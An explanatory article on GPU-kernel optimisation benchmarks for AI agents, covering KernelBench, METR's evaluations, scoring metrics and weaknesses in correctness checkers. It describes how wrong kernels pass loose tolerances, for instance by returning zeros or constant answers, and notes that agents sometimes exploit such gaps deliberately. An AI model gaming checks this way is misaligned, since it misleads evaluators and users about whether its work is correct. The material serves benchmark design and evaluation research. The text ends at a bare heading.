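# Benchmarks that ask AI agents to speed up GPU kernels and training code

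## What is a GPU kernel, and why are AI agents asked to speed kernels up?

A kernel-optimisation benchmark gives an AI agent working code for a graphics processing unit (GPU) and tests how much faster the agent can make it run without changing what it computes. Companies train and run most large neural networks on GPUs. An agent here is a language model that can repeatedly write, run and time code without human help. Each benchmark has a test harness, a program that runs the agent's code, rejects it if the output is wrong and otherwise measures its running time. The usual score is the speedup, which is the running time of some baseline code divided by that of the agent's code.

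AI companies and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, treat such scores as one sign of how far AI systems could take over the work of building AI. METR published *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* in February 2025.

### Kernels, memory and fusion

A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU and carries out one step of a neural network's computation, such as multiplying two matrices. The computer's main processor launches the kernel, and many threads then run the same code at once, as NVIDIA's *Intro to CUDA C++* explains. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, the announcement of an early and widely used benchmark, gives a kernel for about the simplest case, adding two lists of numbers. Each thread computes its position in the lists, checks that the position is not past the end, and adds the pair of numbers there. The surrounding code groups the threads into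 blocks of 256 and launches enough blocks to cover the lists.

For an operation this simple, the addition takes almost no time. Most of the running time is spent fetching the numbers and putting the results back. A GPU keeps its data in a large main memory outside the processor chip, and only small, fast stores sit next to the arithmetic units. *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles*, a 2022 essay by Horace He, an engineer on the PyTorch team, compares the arithmetic units to a factory and the main memory to a distant warehouse, with every kernel moving materials in and products out. The essay cites operation counts for BERT, an older language model, in which everything other than matrix multiplication makes up only 0.2% of the arithmetic. But the GPU ran the simple element-by-element steps at about 1/700 of the rate it reached on the matrix multiplications, so they took far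 more time than their share of the arithmetic would suggest.

Fusion reduces the time spent moving data by merging several operations into one kernel, so that intermediate results don't have to be written to main memory and read back. For example, a program might take the cosine of every number in a list and then the cosine of each result. Two separate kernels would read the list, write the first results, read them again and write the second results, making four passes over memory. A fused kernel reads each number once, computes both cosines on the chip and writes only the final result, so it takes nearly the same time as computing a single cosine.

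### PyTorch, torch.compile, CUDA and Triton

Most AI researchers never write a kernel. They write in PyTorch, a Python library in which adding two lists is written `a + b`, and PyTorch launches ready-made kernels for each operation. In its default mode, called eager mode, PyTorch runs operations one at a time and so cannot fuse them.

A researcher can turn on torch.compile with one extra line of code. This compiler analyses a longer stretch of the program before running it and generates fused kernels. The host who introduced Horace He's talk *Building Machine Learning Systems for a Trillion Trillion Floating Point Operations* put the speedup at 2 to 4 times. That was a passing remark, not a measurement, but it is a good reason to ask how much of any speedup over plain PyTorch could have been achieved with torch.compile alone.

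To go further, engineers write kernels by hand. CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, gives them close control over how threads divide the work and which data stays on the chip. Red Hat's *Democratizing AI Accelerators and GPU Kernel Programming using Triton* (2024) describes Triton as a Python-based language that works at a higher level than CUDA. OpenAI released Triton in 2021. According to SiliconANGLE (2021), its creator, Philippe Tillet, said then that under 25 lines of Triton could match cuBLAS, NVIDIA's tuned matrix library, on 16-bit matrix multiplication, which many GPU programmers cannot do. Agents use both languages, and 80% of the best solutions in METR's experiments contained Triton or CUDA code.

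### The speed-of-light bound

Memory traffic and arithmetic together put a floor under a kernel's running time. Moving the data takes at least the number of bytes divided by the memory bandwidth. Doing the sums takes at least the number of operations divided by the chip's peak arithmetic rate. A GPU can overlap the two, because some threads calculate while others wait for data, so the times need not add up. But the kernel cannot finish before the slower of the two has finished:

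shortest running time = the larger of (bytes moved / memory bandwidth) and (operations / peak arithmetic rate)

NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* uses this reasoning, and Berkeley Lab's *NVIDIA Roofline intro* gives the same formula, which it calls the roofline model. Kernel engineers call the result the speed-of-light bound. An evaluator can use this bound to find a task's headroom, meaning how much faster than the starting code a correct solution could be.

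For example, NVIDIA lists a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100, a data-centre GPU that it announced in spring 2022 (NVIDIA, 2022). It also lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit matrix arithmetic, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a feature that doubles the rate for matrices with a suitable pattern of zeros. According to the University of Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page, the rate is half as high without sparsity, which gives about 989 trillion.

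A first example is a program that multiplies each of 2^28 numbers (about 268 million) by a constant and then adds another constant. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number, the list fills 537 megabytes, and reading or writing it once takes 0.16 milliseconds at the H100's full memory bandwidth. Two separate kernels each read and write the list, which takes 0.64 milliseconds in total. One fused kernel reads and writes it only once, which takes 0.32 milliseconds. The 537 million arithmetic operations do not run on the matrix units, but they need only 0.008 milliseconds at the 67 trillion operations per second that NVIDIA lists for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Memory bandwidth is therefore the limit, and fusion can give at most a 2× speedup. The H100's 50-megabyte cache does not change this much, because the list is more than ten times as large. If an agent reports a 5× speedup here, either the original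 kernels were running well below full bandwidth or the new code skips some of the computation.

By contrast, arithmetic limits the speed of multiplying two 8192 × 8192 matrices. Each of the 8192² entries in the result is a sum of 8192 products, and each product requires one multiplication and one addition. The total is 2 × 8192³, or 1.1 trillion operations, which take 1.11 milliseconds at 989 trillion per second. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves 403 megabytes, which takes only 0.12 milliseconds, about a ninth as long. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* expresses this as a ratio of about 2,730 operations per byte moved. On an H100, arithmetic and data movement take equal time at about 295 operations per byte.

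Fusion would save little time here. If the program went on to set all negative entries of the result to zero, as neural networks often do, folding that step into the multiplication would save at most 0.08 milliseconds, or about 7% of the total. The multiplication itself also leaves little room for improvement. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) reports that well-tuned matrix kernels already reach 80 to 90% of the H100's peak, so a kernel that reached the full peak would be only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast.

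The formula is a simplification, and its bound can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Real kernels often run slower than the bound even when the code is good. On small inputs, the GPU does not have enough parallel work to stay busy, and launching kernels from Python can take longer than the computation. Chips also slow down when they reach their power or temperature limits. The bound can be too pessimistic when it counts operations from the sizes of the matrices alone. For example, one KernelBench task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere off the diagonal. A full matrix multiplication spends nearly all its operations on those zeros. Several models instead wrote kernels that scale each row by one number, which gives the same answer. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found that these kernels ran more than 12 times as fast as PyTorch. Lin, Modi and colleagues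 (2026) acknowledge that the automatic calculation in *SOL-ExecBench*, an NVIDIA benchmark that scores kernels by how near they come to the bound, overlooks shortcuts that depend on the values in the data.

### How much work it takes to get near the bound

In the attention step, a language model compares every token (a word or piece of a word) with every other. For a text of 8,192 tokens, each comparison table has 8192 × 8192 entries, as many as each matrix in the example above. A plain implementation writes these tables to main memory and reads them back. FlashAttention, a family of hand-written kernels, fuses the whole step and processes the tables in small tiles that stay on the chip.

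FlashAttention's second version was good code for the previous generation of GPUs but reached only 35% of the H100's peak speed. The third version reached up to 75%. Six specialists published it in July 2024, more than two years after the H100 was announced. Part of the difficulty was that the H100 computes exponentials slowly, at 3.9 trillion per second, or about 1/256 of its matrix rate. Attention needs only about one exponential for every 512 matrix operations, but at that rate the exponentials can take half as long as the matrix work. Shah and colleagues had one group of threads compute exponentials while another multiplied matrices, which in one configuration raised the speed from 570 to between 620 and 640 trillion operations per second.

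Engineers have to do this kind of work again for each new chip and each new model design. Lin and colleagues point out that a single leading model may contain dozens of operations that need their own kernels, and argue that manual optimisation cannot keep up indefinitely.

### The agent's loop

An agent starts from reference code, a slow but trusted implementation, usually in PyTorch, whose outputs define what is correct. It writes a replacement and submits it. If the replacement does not compile, the agent gets the error message and tries again. Otherwise, the benchmark's harness runs it on random inputs and compares its outputs with those of the reference code, allowing a small tolerance because computer arithmetic rounds its results. The harness then times any version that passes. Many agents can also run a profiler, a tool that shows whether a kernel is limited by memory bandwidth or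 leaves threads idle. The agent uses these results to revise the code and submits it again.

The software around the model, called its scaffold, controls how these attempts build on one another. METR's KernelAgent ran eight attempts in parallel. Whenever one finished, the scaffold started a new attempt from either the original code or a finished attempt, chosen based partly on their speedups. Most models got 300 attempts per problem, and results were still improving after 200. Lin and colleagues had several agents work separately on each problem for a round, then showed all the valid solutions to the next group of agents. In both cases, the final score counts only the best kernel, so a failed attempt uses computing time but doesn't lower the score.

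### Why evaluators chose this work

Evaluators use kernel tasks partly because a machine can score them, often within seconds or minutes, whereas testing whether an AI system can do research usually requires experts to read its output and debate its quality. The score has no fixed pass mark, so it can keep distinguishing between strong systems until they approach the hardware's limit. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab adds that the task suits agents because automatic checking lets a model turn extra attempts into extra successes.

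The work also takes experts a lot of time. METR reported that human kernel engineers often earn thousands of dollars per kernel, and it guessed that a leading AI company spends about five engineer-years optimising how each model architecture runs. It roughly estimated that optimised kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide. A lack of optimised kernels can also hold back research. A scientist with a promising new kind of attention may find the prototype several times slower than the standard one only because nobody has tuned its kernels yet. They may then drop the idea, or spend weeks on GPU code before they can test it fairly.

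Kernel engineering is a part of AI development that outsiders can measure. METR worries that AI systems could come to improve AI faster than society can adapt, and it notes that many companies' safety policies depend on judging how much AI research their models can automate. Faster kernels may not speed up AI development by the same amount, because kernels are only one part of the work.

The exact score and quick feedback that make kernels useful to evaluators also help agents, and much of research offers neither. For example, no quick measurement can show whether a research question was worth asking. Agents may therefore do better on kernels than on other research tasks. METR was cautious even about kernels. In early 2025 its agents sped up most of the problems it set them, but they failed to adapt FlashAttention-2 to new constraints, and METR did not conclude that they could replace the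 engineers who write such code.

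## How does a benchmark turn a rewritten kernel into a score?

KernelBench set a pattern that many later benchmarks follow, and several of them reuse its tasks. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab described its design and first results in a February 2025 paper. KernelBench has 250 tasks in three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that a good kernel could fuse, and Level 3 has 50 whole neural networks, such as the image classifier AlexNet. For each Level 2 task, a script randomly picked one heavy operation and two to five light ones, and a language model wrote the PyTorch code. People at the lab cleaned up and checked all 250 tasks, but METR later discarded 45 of them as flawed.

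### One task, from PyTorch module to verdict

Task 14 of Level 2 multiplies an input matrix by a matrix of weights, halves every entry of the product, sums each row and multiplies the sums by a constant. The task file defines these steps in a PyTorch class named `Model`. It also contains a function that generates random inputs of a fixed shape and another that supplies the settings for building the class.

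The language model is given this file and must return a class named `ModelNew` that takes the same inputs and gives the same outputs. It can choose which operations to replace and how. In its first tests, the lab asked the model for CUDA kernels, showed it one solved example (adding two lists) and told it to return only code.

For this task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a single CUDA kernel that fuses all four operations, as the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's announcement shows. Each GPU thread handles one row of the input. It computes that row's entries of the product one at a time, halves each, adds it to a running total, then writes out a single number. The kernel never writes the full product to main memory.

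The test harness then judges the code in a fixed order:

1. It compiles the code. If that fails, the attempt has failed.
2. It runs `Model` and `ModelNew` on five sets of random inputs and compares the outputs, with a tolerance of 0.01. One mismatch is enough to fail.
3. It times both versions, with three warm-up runs and then 100 measured runs each, and divides the average time of `Model` by that of `ModelNew`.

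The lab put the speedup of the fused kernel at about 3× in the announcement and 2.6× in the paper. That is a good result, but a much larger speedup was possible. Since the program only needs the row sums of the product, it could add up the weights first and multiply each input row by the resulting totals, which avoids the matrix multiplication. The harness can't detect this missed speedup because it compares the new code only with the old code.

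### The first results

In the first round of tests, each model got one attempt per task and no feedback, so the models were not yet acting as agents. The table shows the share of tasks on which each model's code was correct and faster than plain PyTorch on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% | 36% | 2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 10% | 24% | 12% |
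| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 0% | 0% |

R1 and o1, the two models that reason at length before answering, failed on fewer than 55% of tasks, while the others failed on more than 70%. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found that they did better mainly because more of their code compiled and ran. All the models produced wrong outputs about equally often.

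These scores are now out of date. PyTorch's *KernelAgent*, a multi-agent system unrelated to METR's agent of the same name, has produced correct kernels for all 250 tasks. On Level 1, its kernels ran on average 1.56 times as fast as code from torch.compile. The tasks have also changed slightly, with larger inputs in Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*.

### Averaging over many tasks

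The percentages in the table are values of fast_p, the measure that the lab introduced with KernelBench:

fast_p = (number of tasks with a correct kernel and a speedup above p) / (number of all tasks)

The table shows fast_1. With p = 0, the measure is the share of tasks with a correct kernel, however slow. Raising p makes the test harder.

METR instead used the geometric mean speedup, the n-th root of the product of n speedups. It took the best attempt on each task. If no attempt beat the original code, it counted the task as 1×, because a user who gets a slower or broken kernel can keep the original.

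Suppose an agent produces four correct kernels with speedups of 0.5×, 1.2×, 3× and 30×. The same four kernels can then give any of these scores:

| Score | Result | What a reader cannot tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| fast_1 | 75% | whether the gains were 1.2× or 30× |
| fast_2 | 50% | that a third kernel was slightly faster |
| Ordinary mean | 8.7× | that three of the four kernels reached 3× or less |
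| Geometric mean | 2.7× | how unequal the speedups were |
| Geometric mean with METR's rule | 3.2× | that one kernel ran at half speed |

The 30× kernel accounts for 86% of the sum used to calculate the ordinary mean. If it had reached only 3×, the ordinary mean would fall from 8.7× to 1.9× and the geometric mean from 2.7× to 1.5×, while fast_1 and fast_2 would stay the same. The geometric mean is less sensitive because it works with ratios, so a kernel at twice the speed and one at half the speed cancel out.

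Suppose the agent never gets a correct kernel on a fifth task. fast_1 drops to 60%, and the geometric mean under METR's rule drops to 2.6×. But a geometric mean over correct kernels alone stays at 2.7×, so failing on hard tasks doesn't lower the agent's score. An evaluator who reports that mean needs to report the success rate with it.

None of these scores measures the time saved in a real program. If each of the four original kernels took 10 milliseconds and they ran one after another, the program would take 40 milliseconds before the change and 32 after, a speedup of 1.25×. The slow kernel would take 20 of those 32 milliseconds. Keeping the original code for that step would reduce the total to 22 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.8×. This is a good argument for METR's rule, but 1.8× is well below 3.2×, because speeding up a step that already takes almost no time saves almost nothing.

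### Code that compiles, code that is correct, and code that is faster

A single score also combines three different achievements. *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) reports them separately for 176 tasks in 15 categories, all of which ask for Triton kernels. AutoTriton, a model trained to write Triton, and Claude each got one attempt per task. GEAK and PyTorch's KernelAgent, which are scaffolds that test and revise their code, both ran on the model DeepSeek-V3.2.

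| Method | Compiles | Correct | Correct, as a share of code that compiles | Mean speedup of correct kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEAK | 68.8% | 30.7% | 44.6% | 1.15× |
| KernelAgent | 64.2% | 10.8% | 16.8% | 1.41× |
| Claude | 45.5% | 22.7% | 50.0% | 1.26× |
| AutoTriton | 36.4% | 17.0% | 46.9% | 1.35× |

A fifth method, which the paper calls DeepSeek-Coder in one place and KernelLLM in another, wrote code that compiled on 1.7% of tasks and never produced a correct kernel.

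The ranking depends on which column is used, as KernelAgent has the highest mean speedup but, of these four, the lowest share of correct kernels. Correct kernels often gave no benefit, since 46.6% of them ran slower than plain PyTorch and the median speedup was 1.0008×. GEAK's code compiles on 69% of tasks and is correct on 31%. If the same share of its correct kernels were slower, it would beat PyTorch on about 16% of tasks.

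In one task, GEAK wrote a kernel that compiled but gave the wrong answer. The kernel had to take the exponential of every number in a list and average the results. It read the numbers in fixed-size blocks and filled the empty places in the last block with zeros. It then took the exponential of everything, including the zeros. Because the exponential of 0 is 1, every empty place added 1 to the sum.

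On another task, which selects elements from several arrays of different shapes, GEAK's first version did not compile. Its second compiled but picked the wrong elements. Its third was correct but ran at 0.076× the speed of PyTorch, or about 13 times slower.

Wang and colleagues conclude from such cases that repeated revision repairs kernels without making them faster. Over GEAK's revisions, the share of correct kernels rose from 18.2% to 30.7%, while their mean speedup fell from 1.58× to 1.44×. (The paper doesn't explain why its main results give GEAK 1.15×.) But much of this fall comes from averaging over correct kernels only. After the first revision, the newly repaired kernels had a mean speedup of 1.16×, against 1.58× for those that had been correct from the start, so they lowered the mean even though GEAK solved more tasks. If every unsolved task counts as 1×, the mean over all 176 tasks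 rises slightly, from about 1.11× to 1.14×.

The choice of tasks also affects the score. The four methods in the table were correct on an average of 40% of the mathematical functions and 11% of the fusion tasks. None was correct on any of the six tasks that use low-precision quantised numbers. Wang and colleagues found that a task's category explained nearly three times as much of the variation in correctness as the method did. A benchmark with fewer fusion tasks would therefore have given every method a higher score.

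### More attempts

Counting only the best of k attempts at each task, which evaluators call best-of-k, can raise a score a lot without any change in the model. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab calculated the chance of at least one correct kernel in k attempts from a larger sample of n attempts, c of them correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are wrong. The lab averages the result over all tasks. If 4 of 100 attempts at a task are correct, a single attempt has a 4% chance of being correct, and ten attempts have a 35% chance of including at least one correct attempt.

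In the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's experiments, DeepSeek-V3's fast_1 on Level 2 rose from 4% with one attempt to 37% with 100. But extra attempts only help where the model has some chance of success. On 34 Level 1 tasks, all variants of convolution, the same model never wrote a correct kernel in 100 attempts.

Models score higher when they get feedback between attempts. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% on Level 2 with one attempt. With ten attempts, each able to build on the last, it reached 44%. Adding error messages and test results raised this to 62%, and adding profiler output raised it to 72%. Weaker models gained less, and Llama 3.1 70B never got above 9% on any level.

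Best-of-k also rewards luck. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) ran the model Qwen3.8-27B 20 times on the same text-search task with identical settings. Its speedups ranged from 0.51× to 99.5×, with a median of 9.65×. In five runs it wrote the textbook algorithm, which was slightly slower than the baseline. In four others it looked up several characters at once and split the work among threads, for a median speedup of 79×. A best-of-20 score would be 99.5×, about ten times what a user would typically get from one run. On a task whose baseline already used the hardware well, the same model's speedups ranged only from 1.07× to 1.45×.

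### Separating the model from the scaffold

Scaffolds and budgets usually change together, which makes it hard to say what caused a higher score. METR calculated that the best kernels from the seven models in the original KernelBench tests gave a geometric mean speedup of 1.05×, while three of those models reached 1.81× in METR's scaffold. METR attributes the gain mainly to the scaffold and better prompts, but it also spent up to $35 per problem instead of about $1. Even within METR's tests, the models were tested under different conditions, since o1 cost eight times as much to run and got only 40 attempts instead of 300.

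KernelAgent is an even more extreme case. It solved all 250 KernelBench tasks when PyTorch tested it, but only 10.8% of the tasks in KernelBenchX. Wang and colleagues gave it different tasks, left out the component that divides larger programs into pieces, and allowed three parallel workers up to five rounds of revision each. The two scores don't show how much each difference mattered.

A group mainly at ETH Zurich published HPCAgent-Bench in October 2026 to try to solve this problem. Its 722 tasks include loops, pieces of scientific programs and neural-network operations, for ordinary processors as well as GPUs. Budanaz and colleagues run an agent on a set of tasks, change only one part of the set-up, and run it again on the same tasks. They compare the success rate, the speedup and the token cost separately. For the speedup, they use only the tasks the agent solved with both set-ups, so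 newly solved tasks cannot lower the mean as they did for GEAK.

They made 48 such comparisons with three open-weight models. Only six showed a statistically significant change in speed, and nine a significant change in cost. Pooling several comparisons gave clearer results for some changes:

- **Feedback on speed.** When agents could not check their speedup before submitting, their code ran at 0.86× the speed on 40 loop tasks and 0.81× on 40 scientific tasks. They also used fewer tokens.
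- **Extra submissions.** Agents that could already check their speedup gained nothing from being able to submit more than once.
- **Written advice.** A set of pages on the programming language and on optimisation methods left speed, success rate and cost practically unchanged.
- **The scaffold.** Replacing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, with one of two others changed the speed by a factor of 1.14, with a 95% interval from 0.94 to 1.38.

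The choice of model sometimes made a much larger difference than the choice of scaffold. Qwen3.8-27B's code was 1.26 times as fast as OSS-120B's on loop tasks in C, but 7.3 times as fast on nine neural-network tasks on a GPU. This suggests that the model matters more than the scaffold, at least on GPU work, but the evidence is weak because the scaffold test covered only 20 tasks and two models, and each comparison could reliably detect only a change of about 1.6× or more. All the scaffolds let the model test and revise its code, so the result does not contradict METR's finding that a good scaffold beats a single unaided attempt.

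Even the same token budget may not put agents on equal terms, because they resend much of their earlier conversation to the model at every step, and evaluators differ on whether to count those repeated tokens. With Qwen3.8-27B, the scaffolds OpenHands and Claude Code used about the same number of tokens if each token counts once, but Claude Code used 2.34 times as many if every repeat counts. Budanaz and colleagues count repeats toward their limit, usually 50 million tokens per task, so a scaffold that works in many short steps reaches it sooner.

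Budanaz and colleagues did not test any proprietary models, so their results may not hold for the strongest agents. Their headline speedup of up to 5.0× is measured against code from compilers that parallelise programs automatically, so it is not comparable with the KernelBench scores.

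## How does the checker decide that faster code is still correct?

A checker cannot require new code to match the reference outputs bit for bit. Computers round the result of each addition, so a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, the usual 32-bit format can store 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 but not the odd number between them. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, and so does adding another 1. But adding the two 1s first, and then adding 2 to 16,777,216, gives 16,777,218.

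A faster kernel often changes the order of arithmetic operations because it divides the work among threads differently. Shi (2026) argues in *Beyond atol and rtol* that this freedom to reorder makes bit-exact testing impossible. Many kernels also round more coarsely on purpose. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in neural networks, keeps only 8 significant binary digits, so rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%. However, each number takes half the memory traffic of a 32-bit number, and an H100 does 16-bit matrix arithmetic almost 15 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

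### A tolerance that zeros can pass

Most harnesses apply their tolerance through a PyTorch function, allclose, which requires for every output:

|new output − reference output| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference output|

Here atol is an absolute tolerance and rtol a relative one. KernelBench originally set both to 0.01.

Suppose the correct outputs are 0.004, −0.007 and 0.002. A kernel that returns three zeros without computing anything is off by at most 0.007, so it passes. If the correct outputs were 4, −7 and 2, the same kernel would fail because it would be off by as much as 7, where the tolerance is 0.08.

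Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Checker* that a kernel returning only zeros passes every official trial of a KernelBench softmax task. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1. The task applies it to rows of 393,216 numbers, so the average output is about 0.0000025, which is about four thousand times smaller than the tolerance.

### METR's audit of the tasks

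METR used three filters to choose the 45 KernelBench tasks that it discarded:

- **Outputs between −0.01 and 0.01.** Rounding errors can outweigh the real values in this range. The expression relu(x − 2) subtracts 2 and then replaces negative results with zero. If every input lies between 0 and 1, every output is zero.
- **Outputs that hardly change with the random seed.** A kernel could store one answer and return it every time. For example, mean(softmax(x)) is constant, because n numbers that sum to 1 always have a mean of 1/n.
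- **Outputs that are nearly uniform along an axis.** If all rows of the correct output are the same, a kernel can compute one row and copy it.

METR repaired some other tasks. It varied the spread of the inputs, because the average of a very long random list is almost the same for every seed. It also made recurrent networks that had kept hidden state between calls take that state as an input. METR warned that some of the remaining tasks were probably still flawed.

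For version 0.1, Stanford Scaling Intelligence repaired most of the flagged tasks instead of dropping them. Some tasks averaged everything to a single number and then applied softmax, which always gives 1 for a single number, so the lab reordered the steps. It kept some drastic reduction operations because real networks use them.

### Measuring error against the size of the outputs

Zeros still pass on some tasks. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, examined the first 60 Level 1 tasks in September 2026. By then KernelBench used a tolerance of 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers but still 0.01 for 16-bit ones. The study ran in bfloat16 and excluded four tasks as uninformative:

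| Task | Largest correct output | Do zeros pass at 0.01? | Do zeros pass at 0.0001? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.000004 | yes | yes |
| Frobenius normalisation | 0.00004 | yes | yes |
| Minimum along an axis | 0.0036 | yes | no |
| L2 normalisation | 0.0068 | yes | no |

Two wrong softmax kernels had already passed the check. One cut each row into 384 chunks and applied softmax to each chunk separately, so the row summed to 384 instead of 1. It scored a 1.74× speedup, and Agarwal and colleagues considered it their best result for two days. The other wrote only 0.3% of the output and scored 283×. They investigated that score because no kernel could move the data that fast. Both kernels came from ordinary sampling that was not optimised against the check, though agents also exploit gaps in checks deliberately.

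Agarwal and colleagues then re-checked every claimed speedup with two measures that scale with the outputs. With y for the reference outputs and ŷ for the new ones:

relative Frobenius error = √(sum of (ŷ − y)²) / √(sum of y²), which must be below 0.02

normalised maximum error = (largest |ŷ − y|) / (largest |y|), which must be below 0.05

A kernel that returns only zeros has an error of 1 on both measures, however small the correct outputs are.

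Each measure can detect errors that the other misses. Suppose a million outputs should all be 1 and the kernel returns 0 for one of them. The relative Frobenius error is only 0.001, but the normalised maximum error is 1. Now suppose there is also an output that should be 1,000, and the kernel gets it right but returns 0 for all the others. The normalised maximum error is only 0.001, but the relative Frobenius error is about 0.7.

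The study also compared how much of the output each kernel had filled in, and checked properties that a correct answer must have, such as softmax rows that sum to 1. Checking the row sums is enough to catch both wrong kernels. But the new limits are still fairly loose, since a kernel whose outputs are all 1% too large would meet both limits.

### Few inputs and one shape

A better error measure doesn't help if the test inputs never trigger the bug. KernelBench's five random inputs all have the same shape. Du and colleagues measured what this misses by planting small faults in correct CUDA kernels for 188 KernelBench tasks. They counted only the 7,384 faults for which they had found a valid input that made the output fail the benchmark's own comparison. The official inputs, with the original 0.01 tolerance, missed 16.9% of them:

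| Type of fault | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | a plus sign becomes a minus sign | 8.7% |
| Indexing | two axes swapped | 14.4% |
| Semantic | ties broken the wrong way | 14.9% |
| Boundary | the last, partly filled block skipped | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | threads no longer wait for each other | 27.8% |
| Precision | running totals kept in 16 bits | 78.6% |

More random inputs of the same kind would not fix this. The official inputs in this test lie between 0 and 1, so leaving out a step that replaces negative inputs with zero does not change a kernel's output. Most input sizes are multiples of the block size, and for those sizes the code that handles a partly filled block never runs. Choosing inputs for the faults they expose helps much more. With just two such inputs per task, Du and colleagues caught 98.0% of the faults, and 94.8% of faults they had not used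 to choose the inputs.

The shape of the test input matters most for code that handles leftover elements. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) wrote nine kernels with mistakes typical of language models, and all nine passed a test with one fixed shape. In one softmax kernel, as in GEAK's faulty kernel, the empty places in a block added to the sum. This bug appears with rows of 3 numbers but not with rows of 256, which leave no empty places. In *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (2026), Sarkar found that awkward sizes alone exposed 78% of the bugs without rejecting any correct kernel.

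These experiments used planted bugs, so they show which errors a check can miss, not how often agents make them.

### How many accepted kernels are wrong?

*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) re-examined 6,988 model-written kernels for KernelBench's Level 2 that had passed random testing. The kernels came from Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer. The paper's tool takes one output position and uses a solver to search for any input on which the kernel and the reference program disagree there, whereas random testing checks every output on a few inputs.

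One faulty kernel was supposed to sum 64 numbers but summed only 32. The next step was GELU, a function that turns strongly negative numbers into almost exactly zero. With the benchmark's random inputs, the full sum and the half sum were both strongly negative, so GELU turned both into nearly zero. In 400,000 simulated outputs, the two results differed by at most 0.0005, far below the tolerance. With more positive inputs, the results would have differed clearly.

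The tool found bugs in 600 kernels, or 8.6%. Of these, 374 broke the rules of GPU programming, for example by letting one thread read data before another had finished writing it. The other 226 computed something different from the reference. The true rate is probably higher, because the tool ran out of time on 1,175 kernels and could not handle 1,872 others. It also treats arithmetic as exact, so it can't find precision faults. But the collection contains many near-copies, and the 600 buggy kernels cover 68 tasks.

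Shah and Shrestha (2026) report a much higher rate in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*. They re-tested 2,638 Triton kernels that another system's harness had accepted, using new shapes, extreme values, repeated runs and other number formats. Of these kernels, 62.1% failed at least one test, and 39.5% failed in a way that would count as a failure at any tolerance. KernelBench's original check passed 1,487 of the kernels they rejected.

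Most of the 39.5% comes from a single test, which puts infinities and NaNs (markers for invalid results) into the input and requires the kernel to pass them on wherever the reference does. Without this test, the figure falls to 8.7%. Passing these values on matters in practice because engineers can use a NaN to notice that a training run has gone wrong, but the original tasks never tested for it.

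Similarly, 18.1% of the kernels that could take the shape test failed it, though a kernel written for one fixed shape may still have met its task's requirements. Shah and Shrestha examined 31 disputed kernels by hand and judged 16 to be clearly broken, 8 to depend on the tolerance and 7 to be out of scope. The 62.1% is therefore a better estimate of the share of kernels that are unsafe as general replacements for the PyTorch code than of the share that give wrong answers on their own tasks.

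A second collection contained 213 Level 1 kernels from the AI CUDA Engineer. Not counting precision failures, 20.2% of them failed a test. Nearly all of these failed on new input shapes, and only one gave wrong values on varied inputs of the original shape.

Stricter checks also lower the reported speedups. Du and colleagues describe KernelBench-Verified, which adds four hidden kinds of input and a tighter tolerance. With these changes, the headline speedup fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, so the kernels went from faster than the baseline to slower. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that excluding flawed KernelBench tasks cut its own agent's average speedup from 3.13× to 1.49×.

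### Gradients and varied shapes

KernelBench tests only the forward pass, which computes a network's output. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes gradients, or how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. PyTorch works out the backward pass for its own operations but not for a hand-written CUDA kernel, so someone has to write a second kernel for the backward pass. A kernel can therefore pass every KernelBench test and be unusable for training. Forward-only tests can also make fusion look easier than it is, because the backward pass often needs intermediate results that a fused kernel must either save or compute again.

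Some newer benchmarks fill these gaps:

- **robust-kbench**, by Lange and colleagues, tests forward and backward passes with several input settings and starting weights. Their agent reached speedups of up to 2.5× on forward passes and less on backward passes.
- **SOL-ExecBench** has 46 backward passes among its 235 tasks. Lin and colleagues test most tasks on 16 sets of input sizes, with batches of 1 to 64 and sequences of 128 to 8,192 tokens.
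- **BackendBench** takes input shapes from real models and, according to Lin and colleagues, covers training in part.
- **FlashInfer-Bench** uses shapes recorded from systems that serve language models, but has no backward passes.

Even correct gradients on test inputs do not guarantee that a whole training run stays stable, which engineers have to test separately.

### Tight or loose?

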